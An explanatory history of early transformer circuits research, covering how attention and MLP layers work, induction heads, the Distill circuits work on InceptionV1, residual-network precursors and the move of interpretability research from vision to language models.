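# The turn to transformer circuits and induction heads, 2021 to 2022

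## How transformers work and what circuits research on vision models had found

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a neural network's computations from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, the numbers the network computes for a given input. Chris Olah, who had led such work on image classifiers at OpenAI, resumed it with new colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, this time on transformers, the networks behind modern language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (December 2021) worked out how very small transformers compute. They found the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Three months later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that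 these heads may account for most of what large language models gain from earlier text in their input. They rated their evidence as strong for small, simplified models and mainly correlational for large ones.

The motive for this research was safety. Developers train language models rather than write them, and years after training ends, developers and users keep discovering new abilities, some of them harmful. If researchers could turn a model's weights into something like readable source code, they might find harmful behaviour before it causes problems.

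### One sentence through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Language models such as GPT-3, presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), keep only the decoder. The decoder's only task is to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, such as the word that follows "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

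A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. The text here has nine tokens if each word is one token and the full stop is another. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds information about the token's position, so the "cat" in second place and the "cat" in ninth start with slightly different vectors. In GPT-3, each vector has 12,288 numbers.

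A transformer keeps one running vector for each position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream and build their analysis on it. GPT-3 stacks 96 pairs of layers, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. Transformers also rescale the vectors, a step called layer normalisation that circuit analyses usually leave out of the algebra.

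An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head moves information from some positions to others. It multiplies the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three learned matrices to get three much shorter vectors: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The match between a query and a key determines how much information passes between two positions, and the value carries that information.

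1. The head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ and divides by the square root of the key's length: $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$. It sets the score of every position after $i$ to minus infinity, because the model must not draw on words it has yet to predict.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1: $A_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij}) / \sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})$.
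3. The head adds up the values in proportion to these weights, multiplies the sum by a fourth learned matrix and adds the result, $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, to the running vector at position $i$.

Suppose a head at the second "cat" gives "sat" a score of 3 and each of the other eight positions a score of 0. Since $\exp(3)$ is about 20.1 and $\exp(0)$ is 1, "sat" receives a weight of 20.1/28.1, or 0.72, and the others receive 0.036 each. Researchers would say the head attends mainly to "sat".

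A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length: $W_2 \max(0, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Vaswani and colleagues used 2,048 neurons for vectors of 512 numbers, and a ratio of four to one remained typical. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that attention heads usually route and combine information across positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts.

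After the last layer, the model multiplies the running vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, just as it turned attention scores into weights. With a toy vocabulary of "sat", "slept" and "ran" and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7.

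Training measures a model's error on each token by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The unit of loss is the nat. In the toy example, the loss is 0.17 nats if the next token is "sat" and 3.17 nats if it is "ran". A model that gave equal probability to each of 37,000 tokens, the size of Vaswani and colleagues' English–German vocabulary, would have a loss of 10.5 nats on every token. A transformer predicts the next token at every position at once, so the nine tokens of the example supply eight predictions to score. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss over a large body of text, and nobody specifies what any head or neuron should do.

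### In-context learning and ablation

A trained model can use its input in ways that look like learning, although its weights no longer change. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. To get a translation from GPT-3, they gave it a prompt containing several English phrases with their French translations, followed by one English phrase alone, and the model continued with the French. On the general knowledge test TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no worked examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as could usefully fit. Few-shot accuracy is a model's accuracy on a task presented only through examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

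Olsson and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" more broadly. Language models predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start because they have more context, and the size of that improvement is a measure of in-context learning. They compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, and the drop between the two is the token-loss difference. This measure does not depend on a choice of task, but it combines every way that context improves prediction. For example, a surname that recurs in a news story lowers the late loss, as a translation exercise would. A result about the token-loss difference therefore does not show what produces few-shot accuracy, even if the two tend to rise together.

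Researchers use ablation to learn what one part of a model contributes. They run the trained model as usual but remove that part's output, for instance by replacing it with zeros or with its average over many texts, and see how much worse the predictions get. If one head in the toy example had supplied 3 of the 4 points in the logit for "sat", removing it would leave logits of 1, 2 and 1. The probability of "sat" would fall from 84% to 21%, and the loss would rise from 0.17 to 1.55 nats. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads across 34 transformers. A large rise in loss shows that the model relied on the part, but a small rise is harder to interpret because later layers can make up for what is missing. Barez and colleagues list this "hydra effect" among the factors that determine how well an intervention works.

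### The Distill Circuits thread

Earlier research on vision models had already used ablation. In March 2020 the online journal Distill opened a "thread" of short articles on InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. The plan was to work out what each neuron does and how the connections between neurons produce that behaviour. Contributors organised the work in an open chat channel, and the journal labelled the results early-stage, exploratory research. Nine articles appeared in 2020 and 2021.

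The opening essay set out three claims. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, called them "deliberately speculative":

- **Features** are the basic units of neural networks. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. Often it is simply one neuron. Researchers can study features rigorously and understand them.
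- **Circuits** are sets of features together with the weights that connect them. Researchers can understand these too, and can read algorithms off the weights.
- **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

Other researchers doubted even the first claim. Some had argued that image classifiers rely mostly on texture, and that neurons that seemed to track an object only tracked something that accompanied it. Olah and colleagues answered that interpretability researchers should follow the standard of a natural science and make small claims that could be proved false. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

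Curve detectors were the circuits researchers' test case. In one early layer of InceptionV1, ten neurons respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested whether these neurons detect curves or something that tends to come with them. They adjusted the pixels of an image until a neuron responded as strongly as possible, and got curves every time, even when they rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. When they rotated photographs, the response passed from one neuron to the next. They also drew artificial curves, some of which drove neurons to 24 standard deviations above their average activation.

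Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand for one neuron, 3b:379, without seeing how strongly it had responded to them. Strong responses corresponded to curves. The neuron fires in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and the weak responses matched curves less consistently. When the team weighted each case by its contribution to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The team attributed the remainder to labelling errors and noise, and tracing the activations back revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed in many images. The team's drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in a curve could shift the neuron's response by several standard deviations.

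The weights supplied a different kind of evidence. A 5-by-5 grid of weights links each simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to each full curve detector. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along a curve, and when their orientations are opposite, the weights along that curve are negative. The later neuron adds up evidence for short stretches of curve lying end to end along an arc and subtracts evidence for arcs that bend the other way. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built a network from scratch on this principle, and its neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. According to Olah's conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. Olah also reports an ablation in which the team removed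 a detector for heads and necks facing right, and the network then misclassified animals facing right.

This is unusually good evidence for a claim about the inside of a neural network, but it took a lot of work. The team had expected to need a week for the curve family and spent months on it. Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of around 80% in the early layers. Biologists already knew of curve detectors from the visual cortex of animals, but nobody had expected some of the other features the team found. The neurons in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), for example, respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which seems to help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background.

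Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits harder to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found nothing that the three have in common. They called such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds into another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, so the algorithm can't be read from that weight. Olah and colleagues found a possible cause in one circuit. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can still tell them apart, and the network needs fewer neurons. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, meaning that a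 network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

Later work on the same network favours the view that features are directions rather than single neurons. The ten curve detectors had left gaps in the range of orientations they covered. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. This revealed more curve detectors in the gaps and split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts.

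Universality had the least evidence. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, but called this evidence "anecdotal". Six years later, Barez and colleagues found support for a weak version, in which different models arrive at similar algorithms, and much less for a strong one, in which their internal representations also converge. The 2020 comparison covered only image models, and at the end of 2021 Elhage and colleagues knew of no comparable project on transformers or language models.

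## Earlier ideas that treat a network's layers as additions to a running sum

Elhage and colleagues could use existing mathematics for such a project. Researchers had built networks whose layers add to a running vector long before the transformer, and from 2016 they had worked out much of what this design means for understanding the networks.

### From gated memory to a plain sum

The long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, reads a sequence one item at a time. It carries a memory from each step to the next and adds to it instead of recomputing it. Learned gates control how much it adds.

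Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, applied the same idea to depth. Very deep networks were hard to train because the signal that adjusts the weights has to pass back through every layer and tends to fade on the way. A highway layer computes a new vector $H(x)$ from its input $x$ and mixes the two:

$$y = T(x) \cdot H(x) + (1 - T(x)) \cdot x$$

The gate $T(x)$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the vector. Where it is near 0, the layer copies its input, and where it is near 1, the layer replaces it. In a longer paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), the same researchers trained highway networks of up to 100 layers on handwritten digits about as easily as shallow ones. In an early use of ablation, they also set the gates to 0 in one layer at a time in trained 50-layer networks. About 60% of the layers contributed almost nothing on the digits. On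 CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, removing any of the first 40 or so layers noticeably hurt performance.

Residual networks, or ResNets, dropped the gates. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to its input: $y = x + F(x)$. The original design then set negative entries of the sum to zero. The same team removed that last step a few months later. As He, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), if nothing but addition happens on the route around the blocks, the vector after $L$ blocks is exactly the input plus everything the blocks have added:

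$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} F_i(x_i)$$

Their experiments suggested that networks do better when that route is kept clear. A 110-layer ResNet misclassified 6.61% of test images on CIFAR-10, a set of similar photographs in ten classes. When the team halved both the running vector and the correction at every block, the error rose to 12.35%. Moving the non-linear steps inside the blocks lowered the original network's error to 6.37%.

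This equation describes what Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. They trace the idea to LSTMs, highway networks and ResNets, and note that transformers follow it more strictly than ResNets usually do. Apart from normalisation, a transformer layer reads from the running sum with one matrix multiplication and writes back to it with another, and no non-linear function acts on the sum itself.

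### Many short paths or one repeated estimate

A sum of this kind can be expanded further, because each block's input is itself a sum. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, called the result the "unraveled view". For two blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$ and an input $y_0$:

$$y_1 = y_0 + f_1(y_0)$$

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

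In a network with two blocks, information can reach the output by four paths: around both blocks, through only the first, through only the second, or through both. A third block doubles the number to eight, since each path can go through it or around it. A network with $n$ blocks therefore has $2^n$ paths, which is about 18 quadrillion for 54 blocks.

The four routes are not four separate terms, however. A non-linear $f_2$ applied to a sum doesn't give the same result as $f_2$ applied to each part. If the blocks only multiplied by matrices $F_1$ and $F_2$, the expansion would be exact:

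$$y_2 = y_0 + F_1 y_0 + F_2 y_0 + F_2 F_1 y_0$$

An attention-only transformer is close to linear, because only its normalisation and its calculation of attention weights are nonlinear. This later made path expansion useful on language models.

Veit and colleagues tested their view by deleting blocks from trained networks. In a 15-layer network of the older type, where each layer passes its output only to the next, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, deleting most single blocks made no noticeable difference, even though each deletion removes half the paths. Deleting ten blocks leaves about one path in a thousand, yet the network still classified around 80% of images correctly. Error rose gradually as the team shuffled the blocks further out of order.

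They then measured how much of the training signal each path carries. More than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all the signal came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. A network trained only on short paths had an error of 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%. Littwin and Wolf (2016) qualified this finding in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, showing that the paths that matter are mostly shallow early in training and become deeper as it goes on.

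Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) offered another explanation for the deletion results in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They asked how a block could work in so many different subnetworks if the meaning of its input changed from one to the next. They proposed that the blocks in a stage of the network all estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and later ones improve it, so removing a block only makes the result less precise. If so, the average difference between an early estimate and the final value should be zero. In a 50-layer ResNet run on 5,000 images, it was close to zero in three of the four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The last stage underestimated the final values.

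Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more exact meaning. When a block adds a small correction $F(h)$ to the running vector $h$, the loss changes by approximately

$$F(h) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

where the second factor, the gradient, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the loss, so it should push corrections to point the other way. The team measured the angle in several ResNets and found this for all blocks, most clearly for the later ones. But the first few blocks in some networks changed the vector by up to twice its own length, and removing the very first was catastrophic. Those blocks seem to build a representation that later blocks refine.

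The team also attached the network's final classifier after each block of the last stage. Accuracy rose gradually from one block to the next, so the classifier could already use the intermediate vectors. Three years later, a blogger tried much the same thing on a language model.

### Reading predictions from the running vector

The blogger, who writes as nostalgebraist, described the "logit lens" on the forum LessWrong in August 2020. The largest GPT-2 model, a predecessor of GPT-3, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. The method takes the model's own last step and applies it early:

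1. Run the model on a text and save the running vector at each position after each layer.
2. Normalise a saved vector and multiply it by the unembedding matrix to get logits for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.
3. Compare the resulting probabilities with the model's final prediction, for instance by finding how highly the intermediate layer ranks the token that the model ends up favouring.

The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes a word of the right grammatical type. By the middle of the network the prediction was often good, and later layers adjusted it. For the fragment "GPT-3, an aut", an early prediction was "autoreceptor" and the final one was "autoregressive". In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word became the top prediction only in the last few layers. nostalgebraist was puzzled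 that this copying, which is the kind induction heads do, appeared so late when the repetition was already in the input.

The lens works to the extent that layers use the same coordinates for the same things, which the additive structure encourages but does not guarantee. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Adding a separate learned transformation for each layer made the predictions converge smoothly towards the final one. The original lens can therefore miss information that an intermediate layer holds in a different form.

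The algebra behind the logit lens also makes it possible to separate each layer's contribution to a logit. The last vector is a sum, so multiplying it by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding the results. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) derive the lens this way in *Formulation*, a set of course notes. Suppose that, leaving normalisation aside, the embedding contributes 0.5 to the logit for "sat", the first layer 1 and the second layer 2.5. The lens shows the running totals of 0.5, 1.5 and 4. Elhage and colleagues instead looked at the separate contributions and traced each one back through the weights towards the input tokens. They say they made an observation similar to nostalgebraist's but decided that the residual stream is not the fundamental object to study.

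A few months after the logit lens, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, split up the output of MLP layers in a similar way. Written with one term per neuron and without its constants, an MLP layer's output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\, x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to the input, and a value $v_i$, which the layer adds to the running vector in proportion to that response. Vaswani and colleagues had already pointed out that this resembles attention, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). Geva and colleagues wanted to know what these key-value memories contain.

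Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16 they were more often about meaning, such as texts about television programmes. One person labelled each key, and the researchers did not examine weaker activations, which had been harder to explain in InceptionV1's curve detectors.

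The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output embedding, as in the logit lens, and checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the key's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority of neurons. A typical input activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single memory. Researchers still use this view of MLP layers, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is one recent comparison. The 2021 framework also describes MLP layers as adding to a running sum, but Elhage and colleagues had little success in interpreting the neurons and concentrated on attention.

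### Paths through attention layers

The closest precursor came from a proof about why transformers need skip connections, the routes that carry a vector around a layer unchanged. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, put the vectors for all positions into a matrix $X$, with one row per position. An attention head $h$ then adds $P_h X W_h$. The matrix $P_h$ contains the attention weights and mixes rows. $W_h$ combines the head's value and output matrices and acts on each row separately. With skip connections, two layers expand to

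$$X + \sum_h P^1_h X W^1_h + \sum_g P^2_g X W^2_g + \sum_{g,h} P^2_g P^1_h\, X\, W^1_h W^2_g$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads in the first layer and $g$ over those in the second. If each layer has 12 heads, the sum has one path that skips both layers, 24 that use one head and 144 that use two, or 169 in all. In general, $L$ layers of $H$ heads have $(H+1)^L$ paths. These paths are separate terms that add up exactly, unlike the routes through a ResNet.

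Dong and colleagues used the expansion to prove that, without skip connections and MLP layers, attention makes the rows of $X$ more and more alike until every position holds the same vector, a state they call rank collapse. Each head replaces a row with a weighted average of rows. As the rows become similar, so do the attention weights at different positions, which makes the rows converge faster. Under certain conditions on the size of the weights, the remaining difference between rows is roughly cubed at each layer. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. Skip connections can prevent this, because one path always carries the input through unchanged.

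When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT and two other well-known transformers, the rows did collapse quickly. They also trained small transformers on three tasks, including sorting letters, and tested paths of different lengths separately. Paths through one head kept much of the accuracy, while long paths did little better than guessing. They concluded, as Veit and colleagues had for ResNets, that the network relies almost entirely on short paths. But even a short path can involve several layers of computation, because the attention weights in $P^2_g$ depend on what the first layer wrote. In a path through a single second-layer head, heads outside the path may therefore affect which positions that head attends to. The expansion does not explain those weights. Elhage and colleagues later expanded the attention scores as well, and the induction head depends on this kind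 of influence.

Other researchers had been studying attention weights directly. Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, made early visualisations of them. Much of the later work examined BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Some of these studies matched individual heads to grammatical relations. They described where heads attend, but usually didn't trace how the model's learned weights produce the attention pattern or how the head's output affects the prediction.

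Researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a prediction. Barez and colleagues cite 2019 papers by Jain and Wallace and by Wiegreffe and Pinter as part of the debate. Critics objected to treating the weight on a token as a measure of that token's effect on the output. One difficulty is that the weight determines only what share of a token's value vector the head moves. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 on "sat", whose value vector has length 2. The head takes a vector of length 0.09 from the first token and one of length 0.2 from "sat", even though it attends mainly to the first. Heads often attend to a token with a short value vector, such as the first, when nothing else in the text matches.

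Elhage and colleagues' account of when attention patterns can be trusted covers only attention-only models. When a head acts alone, researchers can read its attention pattern directly and calculate its effect on the logits. The pattern can mislead when an earlier head has changed the vectors from which a later head forms its queries, keys or values. For example, an induction head's attention pattern shows which earlier token it is about to copy. The head can find that token only because a head in the previous layer has copied information from each token to the next position, and looking at each pattern separately would not reveal the earlier head's role.

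Elhage and colleagues wrote that most of their observations about transformers "aren't in themselves novel", and they named Dong and colleagues' paths as the most striking example of earlier work with the same structure. Even where they had found no published source for an idea, they assumed that researchers who thought deeply about transformers already knew it. They saw their contribution as using the mathematics behind these observations for mechanistic interpretability. Earlier studies of attention heads had described patterns, but Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain the whole computation from input tokens to logits, which they had done only for very small models.

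## Why researchers moved from vision models to language models, 2020 to 2021

*Zoom In* had six authors, but only Chris Olah also worked on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, so most of the evidence about why circuits research turned from images to language comes from him. His fullest statement from the time is an August 2021 podcast episode by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, edited together from several recordings. By then he had left OpenAI to help start Anthropic, and he said he had switched to language models "very recently".

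### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

Olah's last large project at OpenAI already involved language. In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, which combines a ResNet for images with a transformer for text. OpenAI trained the two networks together to match images with their captions. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read text in images.

In March 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues) described neurons on the image side that respond to one idea in several forms. One fires for a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Neuroscientists had found similar cells in the human brain, including one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

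The older vision methods still worked on these neurons. The team used feature visualisation (the pixel-adjusting procedure from the curve detector study) and dataset examples (the existing images that activate a neuron most). According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, these methods made most neurons in a mid-sized CLIP model "readily interpretable". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that feature visualisation was harder in the largest models, for reasons that remained unclear.

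The team also used its interpretations to predict CLIP's mistakes. One neuron responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so the team expected that adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog would make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and it did. Similarly, putting a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple made CLIP classify it as an iPod. Olah thought some people overestimated how serious a safety problem these attacks were. He valued them because a researcher can easily be wrong about what a neuron does, and a successful prediction about the whole model makes such an error less likely.

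Two other findings from CLIP affected how Olah approached language models. First, CLIP could often tell that a photograph showed San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood, but the OpenAI team found no San Francisco neuron and no obvious combination of neurons such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons or in something more complicated. Second, about 5% of the neurons in the last layer concerned geography, which Olah said he "would not have guessed in a hundred years". He concluded that researchers should start from what they find in a network, because a search for expected concepts would have missed these neurons.

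The team studied CLIP's text side less than its image side. They replaced the text side's attention calculation with a linear approximation to see how the words of a caption combine, but this did not explain what determines which words each attention head attends to.

### The reasons researchers gave

Olah's main argument for his new work was about large models more than language. He told 80,000 Hours that large models were probably the greatest source of AI risk for the foreseeable future, that companies would build them in any case, and that they differed in kind from small ones. For example, the largest language models sometimes answered a question correctly but got it wrong when it was phrased differently. Smaller models struggled to say anything coherent, so nobody could study this problem in them. He had in mind language models like GPT-3, with hundreds of billions of parameters. When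 the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that such models might matter more than image classifiers, Olah discussed only whether circuits methods would work on the language models.

Scaling laws made it likely that models would keep growing. These are regularities in how a model's loss $L$ falls as its number of parameters $N$ rises:

$$L = a N^{-k}$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. If $k$ were 0.1, a model with ten times as many parameters would have a 21% lower loss, whether the smaller model had a million parameters or a billion. Olah had not worked on scaling laws himself, but close collaborators had, including Jared Kaplan, who later co-authored both transformer papers.

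Particular abilities improve less smoothly. Olah pointed out that models below a certain size fail at some kinds of arithmetic that larger models can suddenly do. He suggested that the smooth overall curve might be the sum of many sudden improvements, each perhaps a phase change in an underlying circuit. In 2021 Anthropic already wanted to study this possibility, which is the question behind the 2022 paper on induction heads.

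Another reason was access to the newest models. Olah estimated that safety researchers who depended on other people's models worked one to three years behind the newest ones. A team inside a company that trained large models might lose six months to a year if it did not work closely with the people training them, and university groups would lose more. He gave the CLIP project as an example of research that needed such access. However, OpenAI released the weights of the mid-sized CLIP model with the March article, only two months after announcing CLIP.

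Access to large models explains the research programme better than it explains the first transformer paper. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models with at most two layers, which a university group with a few GPUs could probably have trained. Large models mattered more for the 2022 paper, which tested whether findings from small transformers applied to larger ones.

The openings of the two papers emphasise language more. Elhage and colleagues describe safety concerns about language models in particular, naming GPT-3, the dialogue system LaMDA and the programming model Codex. Olsson and colleagues say they eventually want to reverse-engineer "frontier language models", with up to trillions of parameters. They add that in-context learning matters for safety in itself, because it makes a model's behaviour after a long input harder to anticipate. That is a good reason to study language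 models, but they published it after finding induction heads, so it is weak evidence of why the work began.

Some people in AI safety had wanted the change earlier. *Transformer Circuits*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, responded to the first paper. Its writer was "really happy to see it happening in language models" and had previously argued that interpretability should focus on them.

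### Which vision methods failed

Before any results appeared, Olah expected the work on vision models to transfer well to language models. He told 80,000 Hours that his group had already reverse-engineered a couple of simple circuits related to meta-learning, another name for in-context learning, and that it "seems quite easy". He assumed that features would be in MLP neurons, as they had been in the neurons of vision models, and that attention heads were the new element to account for, but the neurons turned out to be harder to understand than the heads.

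Feature visualisation had no direct replacement. For an image $x$ and a neuron with activation $a(x)$, the method repeats a small step in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

Researchers can optimize an image in small steps because any small change to it produces another image. Text consists of separate tokens, so there is no token a small step from "cat" toward "dog". Researchers can adjust the embedding vectors instead, but the result usually doesn't match any token in the vocabulary. Trying every possible text is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens.

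Dataset examples still work on text, and Geva and colleagues had used them on MLP neurons in 2020. But they provide weaker evidence than optimised images, because the passages that activate a neuron most may have something in common that doesn't affect the neuron. Olah had preferred optimised images because they contain only what made the neuron fire.

InceptionV1 has nothing like an attention head. Its weights connect the same relative positions in every image, so one grid of weights describes a connection completely. A head decides which positions to connect separately for each text, using the vectors at both. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

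$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

This expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is fixed. How a feature at one position affects where a head attends therefore depends on what is at the other position. Elhage and colleagues found this unusual for a circuit. The only earlier circuits research they mention that touched on it is the CLIP study, which looked at interactions between the image and text sides.

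The residual stream also lacks preferred axes. In InceptionV1 it made sense to start by asking what each neuron does, because the network sets each neuron's activation to zero if it is negative. That operation depends on the choice of axes. It turns the vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$, but rotating the vector by 45 degrees to $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, applying the operation and rotating back returns $(1, -1)$.

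Layers only read from and write to the residual stream by matrix multiplication. Suppose someone rotates every vector in it by a matrix $R$, and changes each reading matrix $W_{in}$ to $W_{in}R^{-1}$ and each writing matrix $W_{out}$ to $RW_{out}$. A layer then reads

$$W_{in} R^{-1} R x = W_{in} x$$

which is what it read before. Apart from complications with normalisation, the model's predictions stay the same, while every individual number in the stream has changed. The 500th entry of the vector therefore has no special claim to mean anything. Training can change this. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2026) describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, a condition that a rotation would generally break. In those models, single entries of the residual stream often correspond to recognisable concepts, but the models lose some capability.

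MLP neurons do have preferred axes, for the same reason as neurons in InceptionV1, so the methods used on vision models should have carried over to them most easily. Elhage and colleagues call their lack of success with these neurons "a major weakness of our work". If the running vector has length $d$, a typical attention layer contains $4d^2$ weights and an MLP layer contains $8d^2$, so the group had little understanding of two-thirds of the weights in each pair of layers. Many attention heads also exchange information with MLP layers, so the group could not understand part of the remaining third either. In notes added in February 2023, the group wrote that it had suspected superposition and was "relieved" when other researchers also found most neurons in language models hard to interpret.

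### What carried over, and the end of Distill

Researchers kept the central idea of reading an algorithm from the weights. Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions. A weight means little until a researcher knows what it connects. He noted that researchers often examined the first layer of vision models, where the weights connect to the red, green and blue of the image, but rarely looked at weights further in. Researchers had used feature visualisation to label those deeper layers. In an attention-only transformer, they can multiply matrices until both ends of a connection are tokens, so they need no labels for anything in between.

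Researchers also kept looking for motifs, which are patterns that recur across networks. Olah borrowed the term from systems biology, where Uri Alon and others had looked for such patterns in biological networks. The most useful motif in vision was a family of features that are rotated copies of each other. Understanding one member is enough to understand the rest, which made the curve circuits about 50 times simpler. Olah needed simplifications on this scale because the largest circuit that anyone had studied carefully had about 50,000 parameters, millions of times fewer than the largest language models. Elhage and colleagues hoped to find motifs in tiny transformers that would reappear in large ones.

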